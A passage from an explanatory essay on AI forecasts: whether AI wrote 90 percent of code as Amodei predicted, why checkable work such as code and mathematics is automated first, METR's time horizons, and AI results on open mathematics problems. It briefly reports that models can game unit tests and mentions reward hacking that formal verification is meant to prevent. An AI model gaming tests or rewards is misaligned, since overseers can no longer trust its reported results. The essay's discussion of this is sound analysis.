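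Greenblatt also doubted that reaching 90 percent would mean much. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, so its share can rise quickly while useful output rises only a little. He guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90 percent of their code. A reader expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that engineers at good companies answer for what they merge, so a gain below twofold would mean the quality of Anthropic's merged code had fallen a long way. The reader has a point about quality, but merged code can be sound and still not matter much, such as a polished screen for viewing the results of one experiment. Greenblatt did not expect full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company until around the start of 2032, though he thought it could plausibly come before 2029.

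### Amodei's defence and Anthropic's own figure

Coding models improved noticeably soon after Greenblatt wrote. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 marked an inflection point in November 2025, after which models could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems. This is one experienced user's impression, but it helps explain why the figures for 2026 are so much higher.

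In February 2026 Amodei defended the forecast to Patel. He said that AI writing 90 percent of the lines had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He called this a very weak criterion, far from saying that the world would need 90 percent fewer software engineers. He had never predicted that, but he did not address Greenblatt's objection, which was about lines of merged code, not jobs.

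Amodei also told Patel that he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", when it had been eleven. This may well have been a slip, but it would move the end of his six months from September 2025 to November or December.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish an official number and say exactly what it covered. The word "merged" partly specifies the coverage, but the figure is still the company's count of its own work.

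| When | Months after the forecast | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | – | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | 6 | "70, 80, 90%" | Not stated | Amodei, in Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | 7 | 90%, "on many teams" | Not stated | Amodei, in Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% | Merged code, estimate | Redwood Research |
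| February 2026 | 11 | 90% | Lines of code | Amodei, in Patel |
| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% | Merged code | Anthropic |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile if both describe merged code across the whole company, because a company that had passed 90 percent by February would be unlikely to describe its share in May as over 80 percent. Amodei was probably thinking of particular teams again, or of a wider count that included scripts.

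Greenblatt had expected AI to reach 90 percent 9 to 15 months after the forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic claimed only to have passed 80 percent, so even he may have been slightly too optimistic. But growth from a few percent to over 80 in about 15 months was very fast, and people who dismissed Amodei's forecast as nonsense in March 2025 were more wrong than he was. Krishna's figure of 20 to 30 percent is now far too low for Anthropic.

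### The verdict for the industry and for Anthropic

At the Council, Amodei spoke of "the world" and named no company, so his forecast is most naturally read as covering everyone who writes software. Greenblatt agreed that it looks substantially worse on that reading. Google is the best single check because it is a very large software company that also builds its own coding models. It reported that AI wrote more than 25 percent of its new code at the time of the forecast, then 50 percent, and later 75 percent. If Google never reported 90 percent, the industry as a whole almost certainly did not reach it by September 2025.

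These are also Google's own figures, and the count of "new code" may include short completions that an engineer accepts while typing. Including them would make AI's share look bigger, so this caveat doesn't support Amodei's forecast.

Amodei explained to Patel why AI spreads more slowly than it improves. Individual developers and young start-ups adopt tools such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, many months before a large food company does. There, lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, managers have to explain the cost to the people above and below them, and somebody has to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. This reasonably explains why the industry missed the date, but not why Anthropic did, since Anthropic had the models first and strong reasons to use them. The models of mid-2025 were probably also not good enough.

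Anthropic may not have been the most favourable case, though. Its engineers do newer and stranger work than those at a firm that builds ordinary business websites, where much of the code is repetitive and AI handles it well. Some small companies may well have passed 90 percent by September 2025, and Amodei said that some of Anthropic's customers had.

The way of counting changes the verdict at least as much as the choice of company.

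| Whose code | What counts | Did AI write 90% by 10 September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's | Merged code | Almost certainly not |
| The industry's | Every line anyone generates | Unknown |
| Anthropic's | Merged code, whole company | No, probably about half |
| Anthropic's | Merged code, leading teams | Roughly, on a minority of teams |
| Anthropic's | All useful code, including one-off scripts | Possibly |

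In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), John Gruber argued for counting every line. He wrote it a year after the forecast, expecting to make fun of it, but concluded that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of all new lines of code, because people were using it to make services and apps that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as many lines as they did a year earlier and AI writes ten times as many, AI's share is 10 out of 11, or 91 percent. A forecast about a share of lines can therefore come true without AI taking over any of the work that programmers were already doing. Gruber had no data and was judging March 2026, six months after the deadline, so his conclusion doesn't show that the original forecast was right.

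The twelve-month claim did not come true either, at least for merged code. Two months after the deadline, AI was writing essentially all of the code for some engineers at Anthropic, but not for the company as a whole. Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, so it doesn't count as a failed prediction, but he also deserves little credit for how close Anthropic came.

### Scoring the miss

Greenblatt also tried to work out how much the missed forecast should count against Amodei. He took "three to six months" to mean a median of about 4.5 months. On this reading, Amodei was giving about a 65 percent chance that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months.

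The usual way to compare two forecasters is to look at how much probability each gave to what actually happened. Suppose a sceptic gave only a 25 percent chance of success, and so a 75 percent chance of failure. The 25 percent is an illustration. Greenblatt said he had predicted that the forecast would fail, but he did not publish a probability. Since the forecast failed, the sceptic's gain over Amodei is

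log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35) = log₂(2.14) ≈ 1.1 bits

which fits Greenblatt's own guess that he would have won "a little over 1 bit". One bit means that the sceptic gave the actual outcome twice as much probability as Amodei did. Someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the sceptic by about 2.1 to 1, or 68 percent to 32. That is a modest shift, as it should be for a single forecast.

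The result depends mostly on the 65 percent. If the chance of reaching the target had been the same every month, a median of 4.5 months would give about 60 percent by six months, and the sceptic would gain 0.9 bits. But many people who heard "I think we'll be there in three to six months" would have taken six months as the outer limit. If Amodei meant that he was 90 percent sure, he gave what happened a 10 percent chance, and the sceptic gains log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.10), or about 2.9 bits. Someone who had trusted Amodei and the sceptic equally should then favour the sceptic by 7.5 to 1.

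The sceptic was also taking a risk. On Greenblatt's reading, Amodei would have gained about 1.4 bits (log₂(0.65 ÷ 0.25)) if Anthropic had reached 90 percent by September, slightly more than he lost when the forecast failed.

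## May to November 2025: researchers give checkability as the reason

Early in 2025, company leaders gave dates for the automation of coding but mostly didn't explain why it would come first. Between May and November, several researchers explained why checkable work would be automated first, but only one of them gave a testable deadline.

### "Very verifiable"

In May, Patel asked Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic why AI had improved so much more at software engineering than at everything else. Douglas, who worked on scaling up reinforcement learning, said it was "in part, because software engineering is very verifiable". Bricken said the checks were whether the code compiles, runs and passes its tests.

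Douglas thought the biggest change of the past year was that reinforcement learning had finally worked on language models, and he credited rewards from a verifier. He said that people are poor judges of answers, partly because they favour long ones, and that a verifier gives a much cleaner signal. He considered the evidence conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics, and contrasted both with essays, which take taste to judge.

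He applied the same reasoning to prizes. He thought AI was more likely to produce Nobel-winning science than a Pulitzer-winning novel, because the science has "more layers of verifiability built up". Committees award both prizes, and no computer can check their choices, but scientific work contains many steps that people can test, such as whether a compound does what a theory predicts. Bricken gave an example in which the research organisation FutureHouse had used a model to read medical literature and propose laboratory experiments. People ran the experiments and confirmed that a new compound worked. The checking could go only as fast as the laboratory work, which is the delay that Dario Amodei had described to Lex Fridman.

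Douglas hedged the comparison with "in some respects", and he counted strong assistance to a human winner as enough. AI had arguably met that loose standard already, since half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The comparison has no date, so it can fail only if a novel written by AI wins a Pulitzer first.

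Douglas claimed that software is ahead of essays and novels because a computer can check code and companies can train models on the result of the check. Software was already ahead when he spoke, so he was explaining the order more than predicting it. He also made a dated forecast, but only about software agents.

Later in the conversation, Douglas gave two other reasons. He said coding is immensely valuable, so a company gains more by assigning its next employee to coding than to office software. He also said researchers like to train models on things they admire, and that they respect a model that beats them in a mathematics contest but don't care whether it builds a better Excel spreadsheet. Since a program can check much of a spreadsheet too, money and researchers' taste help explain why coding and mathematics came before office work.

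Douglas also warned that models can game even unit tests. He said agents do well when they have a good feedback loop and struggle without one. They also have trouble with vague tasks, changes across many files, and work that needs a lot of exploration.

Patel asked why AI's ability to use a computer as an office worker does should be only months behind its software engineering. Douglas saw no fundamental difference between the two, though he thought feedback loops were slightly harder to build for computer use. He agreed that by May 2026 an agent would be able to add three effects in a row to a photograph in Photoshop. But when Patel asked whether AI would reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026, Douglas said that depended on whether anyone at an AI company cared enough to train it to. If he is right, a task can be fairly easy to check and still not be automated for years because no company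 has trained AI to do it.

### Wei's five properties

Jason Wei made the most general statement in July, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He noted that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A new diet is the opposite, because anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it helps people would take years.

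His law is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. He measured checkability by five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. It takes only seconds to check a solution.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
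5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei's example of a problem with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Everyone agrees on what "smallest" means, a computer can measure any proposed arrangement instantly, and a slightly smaller hexagon is a slightly better answer. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by repeatedly guessing and checking.

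A Lean proof has the first four properties but not the last, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof and doesn't rank it. Wei thought this mattered little, since a trainer can average many pass-or-fail results. Repairs to real software often lack the fourth property. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found tests that rejected correct code. Code and mathematics therefore differ in how checkable they are, and neither can be checked in every case.

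Wei said that checking makes training possible, and he predicted a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at checkable tasks than at others. He did not say that software developers or mathematicians would be the first to see their work automated, and he gave no date for automating any job. He believed that any solvable problem with all five properties would be solved "in the next few years". This prediction is hard to test because it sets no exact deadline and because a defender can always say that an unsolved problem has no solution.

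Wei's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He pointed out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also noted that a benchmark which is hard to check would struggle to become popular. His law is about the difference between the two kinds, and there are too few hard-to-check benchmarks to show that AI does worse on them.

One of Wei's examples also makes checking look easier than it is. He wrote that a team needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see that photographs load, but only a specialist can find out whether strangers can read private messages or whether the site will keep working with ten times as many visitors.

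Wei thought people could make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a contest problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for a coding problem, but somebody has to write them first. He republished the essay on the same page as *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, where he called the law a "rule". He added that it could extend to finding a better catalyst or a faster car if people built systems to measure the results quickly and in large numbers. A company with enough money can therefore get a task automated earlier by paying for such a system. He also wrote there that the rule does not cover how long AI would take to solve a problem, which fits poorly with the phrase "the next few years".

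Until that month, Wei worked at OpenAI on o3 and on Deep Research, a web research agent. On 16 July, The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) relayed a Wired report, based on several unnamed sources, that he was leaving for Meta.

### Karpathy compares AI with the first computers

Andrej Karpathy made the same argument in November, when he was not working for a frontier company. He had co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, and in 2024 he started Eureka Labs, an education company. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) asked how someone in about 1980 could have predicted which jobs computers would change. He thought the best guide would have been whether a person could specify the work as a fixed set of steps, as in typing, bookkeeping or calculating by hand, because programmers could then write the steps down.

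With AI, nobody has to write out the steps of a task. A developer specifies an objective, and training searches for a neural network that meets it. According to Karpathy, the best guide to which tasks can be automated is now whether a computer can check the work, or how far an AI can "practice" it. In the passage that Willison (2025) quoted on 16 November, Karpathy said that practice requires the model to be able to start again from the beginning, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each.

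These conditions largely overlap with Wei's, but Wei left out the fresh start. A computer can easily reset a coding task by restoring the original files. Resetting a negotiation with a real customer is much harder, even if a computer could score the outcome, because the customer will remember the previous attempt.

Karpathy expected AI to improve quickly at checkable tasks, possibly surpassing the best human experts, in areas such as mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with correct answers. He expected slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine knowledge of the world, context and common sense. For these, AI would have to rely on imitation or, "fingers crossed", on skills carrying over from other tasks. Amodei later sounded more confident that such skills carry over.

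Karpathy argued that AI can be trained on tasks whose results can be checked, so those tasks would be automated first. He gave no dates. The weakest point of his argument is that he wrote of "a task/job" as if the two were interchangeable, when a job usually mixes checkable and uncheckable tasks. Tests can check an engineer's code, but not whether the engineer has understood what the customer wants. His list of tasks where AI progresses quickly also included maximizing the time people spend watching videos. A website can measure that time exactly, but the measurement doesn't show whether the videos are good.

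In a December review of the year, which Willison also quoted, Karpathy called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the new major stage in building language models. In a later talk he gave more weight to the companies' choices, much as Douglas had. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy said users are "slightly at the mercy" of what AI companies put into training, and that a model does very well on the kinds of task it was trained on and struggles with others. He thought AI would eventually automate everything, with checkability mainly deciding the order.

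### A junior engineer's day

Only Douglas gave a forecast with a deadline. He told Patel that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software engineering agents would be able to do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer". He also described this as "a couple of hours" of capable work without supervision. Bricken agreed, but called the distribution "wonky", since agents could already save a whole day on routine website code.

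The best independent measure comes from METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50 percent success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and models usually finish much faster. METR also publishes a time horizon for 80 percent success.

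| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |

The 50 percent figures for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from estimates METR (2026) released in January, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from an analysis METR (2026) published in March. The 80 percent figures and those for GPT-5.2 come from Wikipedia's *METR*. In early March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to a quarter, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. The three January figures predate the correction, so the table somewhat understates the last increase.

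Douglas did not say how often an agent had to succeed. If half the time is enough, Claude Opus 4.6 passed an eight-hour day in February, well before his later deadline. At an 80% success rate, it managed only 70-minute tasks, about a seventh as long.

The gap is so wide because a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

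Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Solving for a chance of 80 percent gives

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a 3-hour horizon at 80 percent. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which corresponds to an 80 percent horizon about one-tenth as long as the 50 percent one. On the same curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 56 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 74 percent chance of completing a two-hour one.

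METR found in March that part of this flatness comes from the fitting. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. With other reasonable curves, recent models' 50 percent horizons were up to 35 percent lower and their 80 percent horizons up to twice as long. METR's confidence intervals, which reflect the choice of tasks, often span a factor of two in each direction.

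The 12-hour figure also depends on a handful of tasks. It drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public, about 15 percent of the total, mostly because Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public problems in optimizing AI software. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. Only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. Correcting for errors in those estimates could reduce the 12 hours by another 25 to 40 percent, though METR stressed that this is very uncertain.

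Douglas's second phrase, "a couple of hours", sets a lower bar. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience, so a junior engineer's day may well correspond to a few of METR's hours. But o3 had already reached two hours at a 50 percent success rate when Douglas spoke. He was forecasting the coming year, so he probably had a higher success rate or messier work in mind. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at two hours was 74 percent, so his forecast was about right if an agent may fail one time in four, but too optimistic if a manager must be able to leave it unsupervised. Stronger models followed before the deadline. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

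### When half the time is enough

An agent with a 50 percent success rate is much more useful when its work is easy to check. If tests reject a failed attempt, the user can run the agent again and pay only for the extra computing. At least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³).

The real gain from repeated attempts is smaller, because failures are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the model succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, three attempts raise the share of tasks completed from 50 to 62.5 percent. This split also fits Bricken's "wonky" distribution. An engineer who knows which tasks the model always gets right can hand those over at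 once, whatever its average success rate.

One of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that an AI may need to succeed more than 98 percent of the time to be worth using for some work that is hard to check and where mistakes have serious consequences. METR can't measure a time horizon at that success rate, because it would need about 300 very varied tasks of each length and has only 228 in total.

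METR's tasks also favour the models. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, like the tasks on which AI companies train. METR acknowledged in its January article that it could entirely avoid overestimating real-world performance only by building more realistic tasks than the companies do for training, which is hard. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an algorithm. The tasks also leave out most of what an employee knows about a project, so METR compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer. That comparison fits a junior engineer reasonably well in the first week, but not after a year in the job.

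METR tested Douglas's forecast under the conditions in which he expected agents to do well, and under those conditions it came roughly true. His caveat about weak feedback loops also held, and a junior engineer's ordinary day includes plenty of work with weak feedback.

Anyone could have reached a similar date by extending METR's trend, without considering checkability. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and it put o3 at around 110 minutes in its paper. Twelve more months at that rate gives 110 × 2^(12/7) minutes, or about six hours, which is close to a day's work. Most of the trend predates large-scale training of language models on verifier rewards. Growth has been faster since 2024, which fits Douglas's account of what had changed. METR's January estimates give a doubling time of 89 days for that period, but its previous set of tasks gave 109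 days, so some of the apparent speed depends on the choice of tasks.

METR has some evidence on the order of automation. Its researchers found fairly similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Code and mathematics lead, as Douglas, Wei and Karpathy claimed. But checkability may not explain the gap with screen tasks, because METR attributes the weak results there to problems such as poor perception, and a computer can easily check whether a model has booked the right flight.

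### When every attempt is too poor to rank

Wei and Karpathy treated checkability mostly as a property of the task, but it also depends on how good the attempts are. In 2023, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people about four minutes. A test that passed only complete solutions to eight-hour problems would have rejected practically everything GPT-4 produced. When every attempt earns zero reward, training has nothing to reinforce, and a researcher could easily conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't suit the work. Some tasks may look uncheckable because early attempts are too poor for anyone to say which is best.

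Suppose a trainer wants a model to reproduce an experiment from a research paper, and an expert lists ten things that a correct reproduction must contain. An early model makes four attempts, and none of them meets any of the ten requirements, so the list can't rank them. A later model, given the same task and list, makes four attempts that meet 4, 6, 7 and 7 requirements. All four still fail as a whole, so a pass-or-fail check would give them all the same reward. But scored on the list, they average 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.22. By DeepSeek's formula, the two best attempts get an advantage of about +0.82 and the worst about −1.63, so the model can learn from them.

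People who wait for a complete success will also miss such progress. If a model goes from meeting two of a task's requirements to meeting eight over three years but still fails the task every time, a slightly better model will then seem to acquire the skill overnight.

Douglas accepted much of this. He told Patel that at the beginning it matters more to have a way to improve gradually than to tell excellent work from very good work. He said researchers used one well-known set of mathematics problems for years because it had five levels of difficulty and began fairly easy. FrontierMath, a much harder set, became useful only once models had mastered the easier one.

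The objection weakens the claim that uncheckable work will lag for long, especially where someone already knows what a good result contains, as with a repeated experiment. In a medical example Douglas gave, OpenAI had doctors write questions and marking criteria, such as whether an answer mentioned a particular point, and found that models could grade the answers. His rule of thumb was that if a person off the street could apply the criteria, a model probably could too. Doctors still had to write the criteria, so this kind of checking takes expert time for every new subject.

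For a novel or an original research idea, nobody can write the full list in advance. Better attempts may even be harder to rank, since a clumsy story is easy to spot from the first page. Douglas said a friend at an AI company had tried to teach models to write well but struggled to find human writers whose taste he trusted. The effort worked "to some degree", Douglas said, partly because his friend had reduced the number of judges.

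## July 2025 to August 2026: mathematics from contests to open problems

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People rather than computers checked the proofs, so the result was weaker support than it seemed for the idea that AI masters checkable work first.

Google DeepMind announced its International Mathematical Olympiad score in Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed it in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. OpenAI had published its own score two days earlier, and Willison (2025) noted that both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

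OpenAI had tested its model itself. According to The Decoder, the model worked under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or tools, and three former Olympiad winners graded its proofs. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI had not used the contest's official marking guidelines. The model's score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold that year, so losing one point under stricter marking would have meant silver.

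Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean in 2024, but both 2025 models wrote theirs in ordinary mathematical language. In *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's team described its method as general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal verification tools. The team counted Olympiad proofs as hard to verify because they were in prose, while company leaders kept giving mathematics as the example of work that is easy to verify.

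For the 2026 Olympiad, companies reported perfect scores. These were again the companies' own reports, so they carry less weight than Dolinar's confirmation.

### Hilton's argument

In the months after the 2025 contest, Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that it was plausible AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years, roughly between 2029 and 2033, while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he meant that AI could produce a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any problem where a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years.

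His main reason was that computers can check mathematical work automatically. The same is true of board games and video games, where researchers built superhuman programs with relatively little effort. He also pointed out that AI had gone from struggling with grade-school problems to Olympiad gold in four years.

Problems written by people can take a model only so far, because a model that is to surpass people must train on problems that people haven't solved. Hilton thought two additions would probably be enough, given sufficient computing power:

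- **Automatic problem generation.** The problems must cover most of the mathematics that interests people and get harder in small steps.
- **Reliable translation into a formal language.** This would let a computer check the solutions strictly enough to prevent most reward hacking.

He expected other work to lag because its results are slow and expensive to judge. It can take years, for example, to find out whether somebody runs a small business well. He thought companies would eventually pay to collect such evidence for valuable tasks, but that building the means to do it could take two to five years or more. As a rough check, he extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, then about 0.01 percent of world output. If it grew tenfold every four years, it would reach about 1 percent by 2033. This is the weakest part of his case, because revenue depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt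 AI as well as on what AI can do.

Hilton deliberately excluded the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. One commenter replied that Hilton's conclusion might depend heavily on this exclusion, because an AI that was cheap and superhuman at every easily checked task could do much of the coding in AI research, and faster research could soon help AI catch up at other jobs.

A more direct objection in the same discussion was that models might learn to check proofs reliably by reading them, as mathematicians mostly do. That skill might then carry over to software and other work that is fairly easy to check, which would reduce the lead of mathematics. Hilton agreed that formalization had probably not produced the Olympiad results of 2025. But he guessed that training still depended on known answers or reference solutions, which run out once a model is better than the people who write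 them.

Another commenter doubted that proofs were what held mathematics back, since some mathematicians say the harder part is deciding what to prove, which a verifier can't do.

### Other forecasts

At a conference in September 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora gave the same reason as Hilton. According to *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025), he thought that reinforcement learning suited mathematics particularly well because answers are so clearly true or false, and that proof assistants would soon replace the people who label solutions as correct.

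Patrick Shafto manages a mathematics programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. His slides for a February 2026 talk, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, date a "Fields medal age" of AI mathematics to "2026?" and a "Millennium prize age" to "2027-2028?". The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

Researchers at the companies were vaguer. Besides Luong's hope of a joint Fields Medal by 2030, Castelvecchi reported that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, thought it was only a matter of time before AI made contributions on its own at the level of the greatest mathematicians. Bubeck gave no date and based his view on how far models had come in a year, not on whether answers can be checked. His colleague Mark Sellke expected people to keep choosing the problems for a while.

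### Problems with an answer key

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, is the clearest measure of AI progress on mathematics whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, of which the best model solved about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

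The two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version with 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The early score may have been too low, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong. But even if 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems were faulty too, and the best model of July 2025 had solved all the faulty ones without getting credit, it would still have scored under 50 percent, so most of the rise was real.

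In February 2026, Epoch AI also added unsolved problems. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that by late March, several models had solved one about hypergraphs, which generalize networks.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, and they became the main public test of AI on open questions. According to Dahlgren, AI had helped solve about 50 of them, less than 5 percent, by late March 2026.

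That figure mixes very different achievements. *AI and Math* (2026), an anonymous set of slides from June, reports that Google's system Aletheia attempted 700 problems listed as open and produced 13 meaningful results, of which four seemed new and nine were already in the literature. People had to examine 137 flawed papers to find the 13. The slides also report that AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent. Lean can reject every wrong proof the system writes, but the system still has to find a correct one. Models have likewise solved only a small share of a set of 68 open Erdős problems that Epoch AI compiled.

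In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument for problem 728 in ordinary language, and a system from the start-up Harmonic translated it into Lean. According to the slides, this was the first autonomous AI solution verified in Lean, though people still had to settle what the question meant before a proof could count.

Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 in April. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Castelvecchi reported that previous attempts began by rephrasing the question in terms of probability, while ChatGPT solved it in its original terms. Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto used software from Math, Inc. to translate the solution into Lean, which accepted it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had been unimpressed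 by earlier AI solutions, called the result "reasonably interesting".

Such translation was still rare. In May 2026, Luong told Castelvecchi that only "a handful of problems" could be formalized and that the rest needed natural language. The slides quote Timothy Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's solutions in 2024, cautioning that his field, combinatorics, may be unusually favourable to AI because it has many explicit questions with easy answers that people never tried to find.

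### First Proof

The Erdős problems are public, so a model may have read something close to the solution. In an experiment called First Proof, 11 mathematicians tried to avoid this by using results from their own unpublished papers. In February 2026 they chose ten lemmas, which are smaller results used in a larger proof, and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI.

OpenAI's model appeared to solve five problems and Google's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that together they solved perhaps eight. In the organizers' own tests, the best public models had solved only two, and outside groups that linked several models together solved just one more. The companies may have used better unreleased models or better software around them. Howlett also raised the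 possibility that people had helped, which Google denied.

People had to judge these proofs by reading them, since only one submission had been verified in Lean. Litt said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models overstated published theorems they cited, or buried a false step in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said the round had shown how difficult checking can be. Months later, Castelvecchi reported that it was still unclear whether some solutions were correct.

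For the second round, in June, the organizers recruited expert referees and published the logs. *AI and Math* reports that the referees judged 39 solutions from four systems. It gives the main result as seven correct solutions out of ten, two that needed small repairs and one that was wrong, but elsewhere it credits the most accurate system with six. Lauren Williams, another organizer, had said this round would focus on models that any mathematician can use. If it did, public models went from solving two problems to solving six or seven in four months, although the problems were different and may have been easier.

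### The unit-distance conjecture

If n points are marked on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one centimetre apart? Four points at the corners of a one-centimetre square give four such pairs, but the four corners of two one-centimetre equilateral triangles that share a side give five. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than n, eventually staying below any fixed power of n with an exponent above 1, such as n^1.01.

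Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture in May 2026. According to *AI and Math*, the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements of n points have more than n^1.014 pairs. At ordinary sizes, n^1.014 is only slightly larger than n. For a million points, it is about 1.2 million. But the conjecture rules out any fixed power above 1, so Sawin's result is enough to refute it.

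Nobody can confirm the disproof by drawing the points and measuring them, because any single arrangement is compatible with the conjecture, so it needs an argument that covers infinitely many sizes. Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, Litt and Sawin, signed a paper that accompanied the result. Gowers said he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, if a person had written it. Litt considered the result the first from an autonomous AI that interested him for its own sake.

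OpenAI researcher Bubeck told the Wall Street Journal that such a breakthrough would have seemed laughable even "a month ago", according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

### The Jacobian counterexample

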